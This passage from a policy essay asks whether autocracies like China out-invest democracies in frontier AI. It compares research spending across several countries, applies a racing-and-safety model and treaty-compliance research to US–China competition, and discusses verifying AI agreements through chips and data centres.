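Chinese state investment is also shorter-term than it looks. Guidance funds officially have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but the local officials who help to allocate them change posts every three to five years and want results before their next review. Many make companies reinvest in the local economy. The venture capitalists who invest the money in companies also want quick returns. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back, with interest, if the company misses a target such as a stock-market listing, and in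 about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Leia Wang concludes that money that starts with a 20-year horizon often has to produce returns within three to five years once it reaches a company.

That is about as long as an American president's term. China's promotion system puts the people who choose the investments under pressure for quick results, similar to the pressure that elections create. The theoretical case for an autocratic advantage assumes that removing elections removes this pressure.

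If share prices keep falling in both countries, the difference between the two systems will become easier to see. Beijing has already shown interest in supporting a frontier lab directly. In May, Caixin (2026) reported that the third national chip fund had been invited to invest in DeepSeek, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the lab as now partly state-owned. Asia Society also attributes part of DeepSeek's valuation to the expectation that the state will support it. Rhodium Group, however, expects further state investment to go mainly to chips.

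### Spending and model performance

China gets surprisingly capable models for its money. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the performance gap in May 2023 at between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. The two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. In August 2026 Goujon and colleagues rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models but well behind them in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

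The 23-to-1 ratio compares money raised by AI companies and leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which pay for their models from other income, so it doesn't show that Chinese labs are 23 times as efficient. The capex ratio of about six to one is a fairer comparison, but much of that money buys capacity to serve customers, which doesn't make the models more capable. American companies need more of this capacity for the large, complex tasks they charge for.

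Arena votes are also an imprecise measure of ability, because they record which answers people like. Two models can look similar in a short conversation even if only one can work reliably on a software project for a day. Goujon and colleagues expected China to take some months to match Mythos, the Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. A lag of months would be small given such unequal spending, but China would still be behind.

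It also costs less to follow than to lead, because Chinese labs can train on the outputs of American models and read published research to see which ideas worked. They give something back, since anyone can download many of their models. In March 2026, these Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

Chinese labs have shown that a country can stay close to the frontier on a fraction of the American budget, but it is doubtful how much credit the Chinese state deserves. Model development is the part of the industry that the state has funded least, and the money behind China's models, including DeepSeek's early ones, has been mostly private. The state's clearest contribution is in chips, where it supplied much of the capital and where China remains furthest behind.

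## Other states: Russia, the Gulf monarchies, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe

The United States spends far more on frontier AI than China does, but the two countries differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap is due to regime type. Other countries can help because they combine regime type, wealth and other features differently.

Russia and the Gulf monarchies are autocracies like China, but their economies depend largely on oil and gas. South Korea and Taiwan went from autocracy to democracy while keeping the same neighbours and the same lack of natural resources. Israel, Japan and nearly all members of the European Union are democracies, so regime type can't explain the differences among them. Because none of these comparisons isolates a single factor, they are more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one.

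### Russia under a long-serving ruler

Vladimir Putin has led Russia since 2000 and for most of that time has faced no election he could lose. If a secure ruler with oil revenue were enough to sustain investment, Russian research spending should have risen.

Russia's R&D spending doubled between 1998 and 2003, rising from 1.0% to 1.3% of GDP, but the share slipped to 1.1% in 2005, according to *International R&D Comparisons*. In 2024 it was 0.97%, according to *Индикаторы науки* (Гохберг, Стрельцова and colleagues, 2026), the statistical yearbook of Moscow's Higher School of Economics. That is less than half of Russia's share in 1990, before the Soviet collapse, and just over a third of China's current share.

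The federal budget supplied 52.5% of research spending at Russia's large and medium-sized organisations in 2024, and companies supplied 32.2%. In China, the government's share had fallen to about 20% by 2019. Both countries are autocracies, but Russia does much less research than China relative to the size of its economy, even though its government funds a larger share.

Government spending on civilian science has fallen as a share of GDP since the invasion of Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Science Funding Drops Below 1% of GDP, Falling Behind Globally*, a Ukrainian article based on the same yearbook, puts it at 0.58% in 2013, 0.47% in 2021 and 0.36% in 2024. The article also puts the federal share of all research spending at about 36%, far below 52.5%. The lower share seems to cover only the civilian budget, because 0.36% of GDP is 37% of the 0.97% total, so military research probably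 explains much of the difference. Protecting weapons research while cutting the rest is what selectorate theory expects of a government with a small coalition.

In 2017 Putin said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and in October 2019 he approved a national AI strategy running to 2030. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the technology company Yandex have built Russian chatbots, but neither is at the frontier. Western sanctions have restricted Russia's access to advanced chips since 2022. Russia's share of the world's publications in electronics and information technology fell from 3.42% to 1.49% in four years, according to UNITED24 Media.

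A strategy document is poor evidence of AI spending, but total research spending gives a sense of scale. Russia spent about $25 billion on research in every field in 2024. If all of it had gone to AI, it would have equalled 6% of what four American companies spent on capital projects in 2025.

### Gulf money, mostly in American companies

The Gulf monarchies look like a better case for the claim that autocracies have an advantage. Their rulers inherit power, control huge state funds and have decided that AI matters. But the headline investment figures mix targets, money raised and money spent.

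Abu Dhabi, the richest of the United Arab Emirates, set up an investment company called MGX in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. In early 2026 MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). By July it had raised $49 billion for its first fund and invested some of it in 14 companies, Quartz (2026) reports. MGX aims to complete about $10 billion of deals a year, according to Semafor.

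Individual stakes can be much smaller. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) describes talks for MGX to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars to a round of more than $20 billion. MGX also joined the purchase of Aligned Data Centres, an American operator. The price of about $40 billion was for the whole company, and The National (2026) names an infrastructure arm of the American asset manager BlackRock among the other buyers.

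Saudi Arabia's main AI company, HUMAIN, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In February 2026, HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI, 15% of a $20 billion round (Fortune, 2026). xAI then merged with SpaceX, so HUMAIN now holds a stake in the combined company. State funds from Qatar and Oman invested in xAI in 2024.

Most of these deals support development in the United States. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* names six of MGX's holdings, and only Khazna, a data centre operator, is Emirati. The fund owns shares in three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is a sensible way to make money from AI whichever company succeeds but isn't a national programme.

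The Emirates also do some AI development at home. An Abu Dhabi research institute has released its Falcon language models since 2023, though they haven't matched the leading American or Chinese ones. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. If completed, it would have about a fifth of China's current total capacity. But OpenAI is to be one of the main users, and the campus needs American permission to import its chips.

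The Gulf funds therefore support the direction claim, since a few powerful men can move billions into AI within two years. They are weaker evidence of an autocrat's power to command capital than they used to be, because MGX has begun to raise money from outside investors. The Next Web's *MGX raises a $50bn AI fund and is already spending it* compares MGX to a global asset manager. The fund also has not existed long enough to show whether it would keep investing through a slump.

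Oil income could explain these investments even if autocracy played no part. Norway, an oil-rich democracy, also has a very large state fund with major holdings in American technology companies. The Norwegian fund buys small stakes in thousands of listed companies, while MGX makes concentrated bets on private ones, so regime type may affect how much risk a government can take with public money. In both countries, though, oil money helps pay for technology that others develop.

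### South Korea and Taiwan before and after democracy

If democracy shortens a government's time horizon, research spending should suffer when a country democratises. In South Korea, mass demonstrations in 1987 brought back direct presidential elections, and a civilian president took office in 1993, as *Innovation–Development Detour in South Korea* recounts. Taiwan ended nearly four decades of martial law in 1987 and first elected its president directly in 1996.

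The table shows research spending as a percentage of GDP. The Korean figures up to 2000 come from Issues in Science and Technology's *Excelsior* and the latest from the OECD. The earlier Taiwanese figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Number of Research Staff, Technicians and Supporting Personnel and Expenditures for R&D* and the latest from Taipei Times (2024).

| Year | South Korea | Taiwan |
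|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 0.42 | – |
| 1980 | 0.77 | – |
| 1985 | 1.58 | – |
| 1990 | 1.95 | 1.65 (1991) |
| 1995 | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| 2000 | 2.68 | 1.97 |
| Latest | 5.1 (2024) | 3.98 (2023) |

Democratisation didn't stop the rise in Korea. It may have slowed it a little, since the share grew by 1.16 percentage points in the decade before 1985 and by 0.92 in the decade after. That slowdown could support the case for an autocratic advantage, but Korea had started from almost nothing, and even the slower pace was about 50% faster than China's average since 1991.

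Private money rose from 36% of Korean research spending in 1980 to 75% in 1985, according to Issues in Science and Technology. An older account by United Nations University gives 48% in 1980 and 70% in 1984. In both accounts, the shift happened under the military ruler Chun Doo-hwan. By the time voters could remove the government, most research money was private, so they had little direct control over how it was spent.

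Chung (2011), in *Innovation, Competitiveness, and Growth*, explains why companies spent so much. The government had pushed them into export markets, where they had to compete with foreign technology, and in 1981 it introduced tax breaks for research. Korea also had plenty of educated workers and a few family-controlled conglomerates, the chaebol, rich enough to take risks. In a study of 51,270 company observations, chaebol companies were more likely than independent ones to invest in research before 1997. The difference disappeared after the government stopped chaebol companies from financing one another.

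An authoritarian government designed much of this, and its elected successors kept it going. Hong's *Korean STI Policies in Technology Catching-up Stage* describes a "technology drive" that began under Chun and continued under later presidents, with companies taking more of the lead. In 1992 the government started a ten-year project to bring Korea into the world's top seven countries in high technology. The project ran until 2001, through a financial crisis and two changes of president, one of which brought the opposition to power. This is evidence against the view that elected governments abandon such programmes.

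The crisis also tested how steady the funding was. Companies' research spending fell by 10% in 1998 and their research staff by 15%. The government spent more to compensate, and its share of the total rose from less than 20% to 27%. Company spending passed its earlier level within two years. Chung thinks the system might have collapsed if the crisis had lasted several years longer, so Korea benefited from luck as well as good government.

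South Korea also grew richer as it democratised, and richer countries tend to do more research. *Boosting Productivity to Sustain Economic Growth in South Korea* (2025) reports that income per person rose from 11% of the American level in 1970 to nearly three-quarters by 2020. Wages rose too, and Hong argues that strikes and the democracy movement made it hard for Korea to keep relying on cheap labour, which gave the government another reason to promote high technology. If so, democratisation may have helped research by raising labour costs.

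Taiwan's record is harder to interpret because the series starts after martial law ended. Research spending rose by 69% from 1991 to 1996, before adjusting for inflation, but stayed at about 1.7% of GDP because the economy grew almost as fast. The flat share therefore doesn't show that investment lost momentum during the transition. The share has more than doubled since 1996.

Companies also became the main funders of research later in Taiwan than in Korea. Public money was still 56.6% of Taiwan's research spending in 1988 and had fallen to 41.6% by 1996, according to Taiwan Today. Private funding overtook public funding before democratisation in Korea but after it in Taiwan, so regime change is unlikely to have caused the shift.

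Taiwan is also one of the best examples of an autocracy benefiting from patience. In the 1970s its government spent $10 million on a deal to license chip technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers there for a year's training. Asterisk reports that within six months 70% of the chips made at a demonstration factory were usable, compared with 50% at RCA's own plants. The state opened a science park at Hsinchu in 1980 and in 1987 helped found TSMC, which now makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

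Taiwan's programme matured under democracy, although a commentary in the Taipei Times (2000) warned that democratic politics made it difficult to favour high-tech companies over traditional ones. The later record suggests that this was a smaller obstacle than it seemed, perhaps because by then the chip companies could pay for their own research.

### Israel, Europe and Japan

Research spending varies widely among democracies. Israel spent 6.8% of GDP on research in 2024, South Korea 5.1% and the European Union 2.1%, according to the OECD. The gap between Israel and the EU is 4.7 percentage points, nearly seven times the gap between the United States and China.

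Hostile neighbours are an obvious explanation for Israel's high research spending, but the threat must work indirectly, because the official total leaves out most military research. For example, the army trains engineers who then start companies. Foreign firms such as Intel and Nvidia also run large research centres in Israel, so part of its figure reflects decisions made abroad.

EU research spending fell from 70% of the American level in 2014 to 60% in 2024, adjusted for prices. In 2024 it grew by only 0.4% after inflation, and German spending fell by 0.4%, while spending in Japan and Korea grew by more than 5%. The war in Ukraine has changed what governments fund. Defence research budgets rose by 11.5% in the EU and 17.9% in Japan in 2024, while total government research budgets across the OECD fell by 4.1%. But EU research spending has stayed at 2.1% of GDP since 2020, so the war has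 so far had little effect on the total.

Japan is a direct test of whether a democracy can keep investing in AI. In 1982 its industry ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic and run many steps in parallel. The ministry brought in researchers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other companies, and spent roughly $400 million. The project ran its full term even though Japan had six prime ministers in that time.

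The same party governed throughout, which may have mattered more than who was prime minister. If so, a long-ruling party can keep a research programme steady whether or not it has to win elections. Despite this steadiness, the project didn't succeed. It built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones. A government more willing to change course might have wasted less.

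Recent public plans for AI in these democracies are modest beside American company budgets, and they are announcements, so actual spending may differ:

- The European Commission said in February 2025 that it aimed to raise €200 billion for AI, mostly from private investors. It set aside €20 billion of this for a fund to build very large AI data centres.
- Japan's government announced in November 2024 that it would provide more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030.
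- South Korea's government proposed about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, roughly three times the previous year's amount.

The Korean plan comes to about 0.4% of GDP in a single year, and the Japanese plan to about 0.2% a year. The European fund is much smaller, at around 0.1% of the EU's GDP spread over several years.

### Which factor fits best?

The table ranks the cases by research spending. It leaves out the Gulf states because research statistics exclude shares in foreign companies. The entries for threat and industry are rough judgements.

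| Country | Research, % of GDP | Regime | Outside threat | Depends on oil and gas | Leading industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 6.8 | Democracy | High | No | Software, chips |
| South Korea | 5.1 | Democracy | High | No | Chips, electronics, cars |
| Taiwan | 4.0 | Democracy | High | No | Chips, electronics |
| United States | 3.4 | Democracy | Moderate | No | Software, chips, drugs |
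| China | 2.7 | Autocracy | Moderate | No | Electronics, vehicles, machinery |
| European Union | 2.1 | Nearly all democracies | Moderate | No | Cars, machinery, drugs |
| Russia | 1.0 | Autocracy | High | Yes | Oil, gas, weapons |

Regime type predicts the ranking poorly. Democracies fill the top four places, the opposite of what the autocratic advantage claim predicts, but the EU ranks below China. Wealth is no better a predictor. Europeans are much richer than Chinese people and Russians are somewhat richer, yet the EU and Russia both spend a smaller share on research than China does.

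Outside threat would explain the ranking of the top three countries but not that of Russia, which is at war. It also fits poorly with the timing in Korea. HistorySaid's *Korea Military Spending 1980s*, using World Bank data, shows military spending falling from 6.4% of GDP in 1980 to 4.3% in 1989, while the research share more than doubled. The economy grew so fast that the military budget still rose, so the fall as a share of GDP doesn't prove that Koreans felt safer. Oil dependence distinguishes Russia from the other six but doesn't explain how those six rank.

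Industrial structure is the explanation that fits best. The mix of industries strongly affects how much companies spend on research overall. In Chung's figures for 2007, Korean makers of electronic components spent 6.3% of their sales on research, and food companies 0.8%. In a country with only those two industries, companies would spend about 1.3% of sales on research if components made up a tenth of sales, and about 3.5% if they made up half, without any change in company behaviour or government policy.

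This explanation is partly circular, because countries have research-heavy industries where someone once paid for research. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped to create theirs, so regime type could still matter at an earlier stage. But the Soviet Union tried to build a computer industry in the same decades and failed, and many other autocracies never tried. Gallagher and Hanson's account of East Asia suggests that rulers needed export industries to survive when they had both hostile neighbours and no oil to sell. Russia also has enemies, but it has oil to sell. Seven cases are too few to test that idea, since almost any pair of factors could be made to fit them.

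Spending a high share of GDP on research doesn't put a country at the frontier of AI models either. South Korea's share is one and a half times that of the United States, but its economy is so much smaller that it spends less than a tenth as much in total at market exchange rates. South Korea and Taiwan have instead become indispensable suppliers of memory and processor chips, which they can sell to any lab that can pay.

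## What the findings mean for an AI race and for agreements

American policy on AI depends partly on what officials believe China will do, and one of those beliefs comes from the autocratic advantage claim. According to this claim, China's rulers will never stop investing in frontier AI because they face no voters, so the United States can't slow down without China taking the lead.

For this argument to work, "they will never stop" has to mean that China would continue even if the United States stopped. Past spending can't establish that, because it would look the same if each country were continuing only because the other was.

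Some invented payoffs show when belief in an autocratic advantage matters. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing against a rival that also races at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If p is the chance that the rival would hold back too, restraint is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above two-thirds. Someone who thinks autocracies never stop would set p at zero for an autocratic rival and choose to race. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the case for it doesn't depend on a theory of autocracy. The first situation is a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. The autocratic advantage claim makes a difference only in the stag hunt, to people who would accept restraint if they expected China to match it.

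The historical record gives little reason to set p at zero because of regime type. Mao's government cut its science budget by more than half in two years, and Soviet leaders gave up their Moon rocket. Neither decision was part of a bargain with a rival, so these cases don't show that p is high. China could also refuse to stop for reasons unrelated to autocracy, such as fear of what the United States would do with a lead.

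Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators saw Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared losing. They expected Washington to tighten its controls further, and thought this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

The United States and China may not be racing for the same thing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that most Chinese developers talk less than American ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They compete on efficiency, winning users, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. Exceptions include the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba. Americans who count every Chinese robot factory as a step towards AGI will overestimate China's effort to build it, although companies can change their aims much faster than they can build data centres.

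### How Americans misjudged the Soviet Union

The United States has made this kind of mistake before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about his missile factories, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after studying photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been four.

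The United States was far ahead, but the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union led helped to start an arms race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built its own quickly and reached rough equality around 1970. Other factors also drove both programmes, including the Cuban missile crisis and rivalry between branches of the American armed forces.

Forecasts of the Soviet economy went wrong in a similar way. In 1958 Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, warned that Soviet industry was catching up, and the next year he told Congress that growth of 8 or 9% a year would leave the American lead "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. The CIA later estimated that the whole Soviet economy had grown by 5.5% a year in the late 1950s. If that rate had continued for another 25 years, the economy would have been 3.8 times as large by 1985. According to the CIA's later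 figures, it was about 2.2 times as large, because growth slowed, eventually to below 2% a year.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later accused the CIA of misinforming presidents about Soviet growth for decades. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) rejects most of this charge. Trachtenberg accepts that the CIA was alarmed in the late 1950s, but shows that its analysts and academic economists had recognised the slowdown in Soviet growth by the mid-1960s, and that newspapers reported it. So outsiders can correct a false belief about an autocracy's staying power within a few years, at least when the autocracy publishes some statistics and outsiders are willing to look at the evidence.

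Research budgets were harder to judge than the economy. In 1971 the Pentagon reported that the Soviet Union was spending about $10 billion a year on military research, compared with $7 billion in the United States. It warned that the American lead in weapons technology, then two to three years, could disappear by 1976. A Senate subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, to check. The office's *Comparison Of Military Research And Development Expenditures* (1971) describes how the Pentagon reached its figure.

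Intelligence analysts started with the secret part of the Soviet science budget. The Soviet government had stopped publishing the necessary breakdown in 1958, so the analysts extended the trend from 1950–57. They converted roubles at $2 each, subtracted what it would have cost the United States to copy the Soviet civil space programme, and counted the rest as military research.

This method greatly magnifies any error in the exchange rate. For 1968, the analysts subtracted $5 billion for space from a total of about $13 billion, leaving $8 billion for military research. Experts used rates from $1.30 to $3.50 per rouble, which would leave about $3.5 billion at the lowest rate and nearly $18 billion at the highest. American spending that year was about $9 billion, so the choice of exchange rate determined which country appeared to be ahead.

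The Pentagon compared about 100 weapons systems in what it considered an independent check. It found that the United States had kept the same technological lead over the Soviet Union from 1960 to 1968, which suggested that the two countries had made equal efforts. But the declassified part of the General Accounting Office study shows that, by the Pentagon's own figures, the United States had spent 11% to 31% more over those years, depending on the adjustment for inflation. The comparison also stopped in 1968, the last year with reasonably firm data on Soviet weapons. The Pentagon believed that the Soviet Union had moved ahead in 1969, so the comparison covered none of the years of the supposed gap.

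The auditors also found more than $1 billion of American defence research missing from the comparison. They concluded that the method might show a trend but could not reliably measure a gap. They did not conclude that the Pentagon had exaggerated Soviet spending, and they noted that the $2 rate might be too low.

Estimates of Chinese AI spending have some of the same weaknesses, including the choice of exchange rate and the mixing of civilian and military work. They are better in that most of the money passes through companies that publish accounts.

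### A model of racing and safety

Each side's beliefs about its rival's effort affect how much care it takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

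A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the leader can safely choose any level up to

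s = Δ/e

or full safety, if Δ/e is 1 or more. A larger lead allows more caution and greater enmity allows less.

The original model assumes that informed teams know the true lead, but it can easily be extended to cover teams that misjudge it. Suppose the true lead is 0.3 but the leader believes it is 0.1.

| Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if the leader knows its lead is 0.3 | Chance of disaster if it believes its lead is 0.1 |
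|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 50% |

In the middle row, overestimating the rival doubles the danger, even though the rival has done nothing. Someone could make this mistake by accepting, without good evidence, the claim that autocracies have an advantage.

Complacency, by contrast, can make a leader lose the race but reduce the chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader believes its lead is 0.3 when it is really 0.1, it chooses safety of 0.6, and the follower overtakes it with safety just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is then about 50%, compared with 80% if the leader had judged its lead correctly. The leader is even slightly better off, because a 50% chance of the rival's success is worth 0.25 to it, while winning recklessly would have been worth 0.20. With enmity at 1, the same mistake would leave the leader with nothing. How much a country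 should fear complacency therefore depends on how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be.

In the model, information tends to increase the danger. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5. Two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's both choose full safety. If they know both, the average chance of disaster is about 42%, because some races are close and the teams in them cut back on safety. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore increase the danger if it shows that the race is close, although it helps when it corrects an exaggerated fear.

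For the United States and China, the implications depend on which measure of the American lead is right. American companies spend several times as much on data centres as Chinese companies do, which suggests a comfortable lead, but the best Chinese models are only months behind. Officials could feel safe or desperate depending on which measure they use.

States and companies differ from the teams in this model in several ways:

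- The model has one race, with one winner. Real AI companies release new models every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next.
- A team's capability is fixed, so the model can't show what happens when one side keeps spending for longer than the other.
- Each team makes a single decision. The United States has several competing laboratories, and the government doesn't set their safety budgets. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, so competition among American companies could be a problem even if China left the race.
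- Safety always costs speed. Some safety work also makes a product more useful, because customers want models that follow instructions.
- The teams can't negotiate, inspect each other or punish a broken promise, which is what an agreement would let them do.

### Do democracies or autocracies keep their word?

Political scientists have studied whether regime type affects cooperation between states, mostly in security and trade. In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Brett Ashley Leeds (1999) argued that democratic leaders face greater domestic consequences for breaking promises and find it harder to change policy quickly. Two democracies can therefore rely on each other, while two autocracies can both adjust quickly as conditions change. In a mixed pair, the democracy binds itself to an agreement but has to worry that its partner won't. Leeds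 found that mixed pairs cooperated least, which is discouraging for cooperation between the United States and China.

But an average over all autocracies may be misleading, as it is for research spending. In *Autocracies and International Cooperation*, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez (2014) found that single-party regimes cooperated more than personal or military ones. They argue this is because party leaders answer to other members of the elite, can't reverse policy as easily, and run somewhat more transparent governments.

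Jessica Weeks argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that a threat is believable if the leader would be punished for backing down. Voters can punish a leader, but so can a party elite or a group of officers, provided they can remove the leader and foreigners can see this. In her data, threats by single-party regimes worked about as well as threats by democracies, while threats by personal dictators worked less well. Her evidence concerns military disputes, so applying it to a treaty on AI is an extrapolation.

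China is a single-party state, which puts it in the more reliable group. But the category is useful only if the party can still discipline its leader. China abolished the presidency's term limits in 2018, and Xi has since removed many senior officials and generals. If the party elite can no longer punish him, then by Weeks's reasoning his promises deserve less trust than those of earlier Chinese leaders.

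In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, one of the inventors of selectorate theory, suggest that states can make promises more reliable by refusing to cooperate with a leader who cheats and resuming once that leader has gone. If cooperation is worth 2 a year to a country for the next ten years, and its partner suspends it after a breach, the country's people or elite can recover 20 by replacing the leader. They will do so if they would lose 1 in the process, as they might in an election, but not if they would lose 30, as they might in a failed coup. The threat therefore gives a democratic leader more reason to keep the bargain, but it is weak against a secure autocrat.

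Elections can also bring to power a leader who never wanted the agreement. President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. But Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, found that autocracies, but not democracies, were more likely to break a military alliance after a leader with different supporters took power. Part of the difference may be legal. The Senate never approved the Iran deal as a treaty, so the president could abandon it alone.

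The worst known breach by an autocracy was secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the United States was cheating too, which is another case of a false belief contributing to a race.

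That treaty had no inspections, and the same government behaved differently when others could see what it was doing. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. After years of denial, the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and wanted better relations, so exposure wasn't the only reason. But the Americans could bargain over a stadium-sized radar they had seen, whereas they could only suspect what was happening inside a laboratory.

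Democracies may be more likely to leave an agreement openly, while autocracies may be more likely to cheat in secret. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to guard against both.

### Binding companies and counting chips

Arms treaties mostly limited things that governments owned. Companies pay for most frontier AI in both countries, so each government would have to make its own companies comply with an AI agreement.

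China could limit training runs faster than the United States. It already requires companies to file public chatbots before launch, and its campaign against technology firms showed that it can stop a business plan within days. The same power makes its promises harder to trust, because officials who can order a laboratory to stop can also order it to continue in secret. An American president would need a legal basis for the limits, and companies could challenge them in court. An American breach would probably be harder to hide, since the firms have rivals, shareholders and employees who talk to journalists. But the United States also runs large classified programmes, and Chinese officials would have reason to ask about them.

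An agreement to limit AI budgets would be nearly useless because spending is too hard to verify. In 1971, auditors couldn't tell which superpower spent more on military research, and companies today can label the same server as research, advertising or cloud services. Launchers were easier to check. Satellite photos let the United States count Soviet launchers and correct its mistaken belief in a missile gap. The first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, agreed in 1972, also relied on satellites. They limited the number of launchers, not budgets, and banned each side from hiding launchers from the other's satellites.

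Chips and data centres are the nearest equivalents in AI. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. South Korea and Taiwan could help, since their companies make many of the parts and know who bought them.

| What an inspector could check | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Companies already publish some figures | Easy to relabel; hard to convert between currencies |
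| Chip production and sales | Few manufacturers | Smuggling; Chinese-made chips that foreigners can't count |
| Data centres | Visible from space | Images don't show what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | Covers the activity itself | Needs access to secret systems |

Small violations are much harder to spot than large ones. China has roughly 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and 1% of that is 240 megawatts. If an advanced chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 240 megawatts would power about 170,000 chips. That many chips could go unnoticed in satellite images if they were inside ordinary commercial data centres, and a laboratory could train a very capable model on them.

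In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check how a company uses its AI chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors could later pick some chips, read the snapshots and check that they matched the company's account of its training run. No country has tried this on a large scale, and it depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

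Verification is also getting harder. Algorithms keep improving, so a limit on computing power that prevents a dangerous model today may not prevent one in three years. Companies can also train a model on another model's outputs, which saves much of the computation. American export controls add to the difficulty by encouraging China to make its own chips, because an American inspector has far better records of Nvidia's sales than of Huawei's.

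### American and Chinese talks in 2026

The two governments are far from any of this. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up official talks on AI, which Carnegie Endowment (2023) called a modest result. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks restarted under Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that the United States also eased some controls on AI chips around that time, while China suspended limits on rare earth exports until November.

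At a summit in Washington in September, the two sides formally set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

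*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from inside the American technology industry to slow AI development. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more details of the plan. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Commerce Department tightened chip controls again on 16 November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology.

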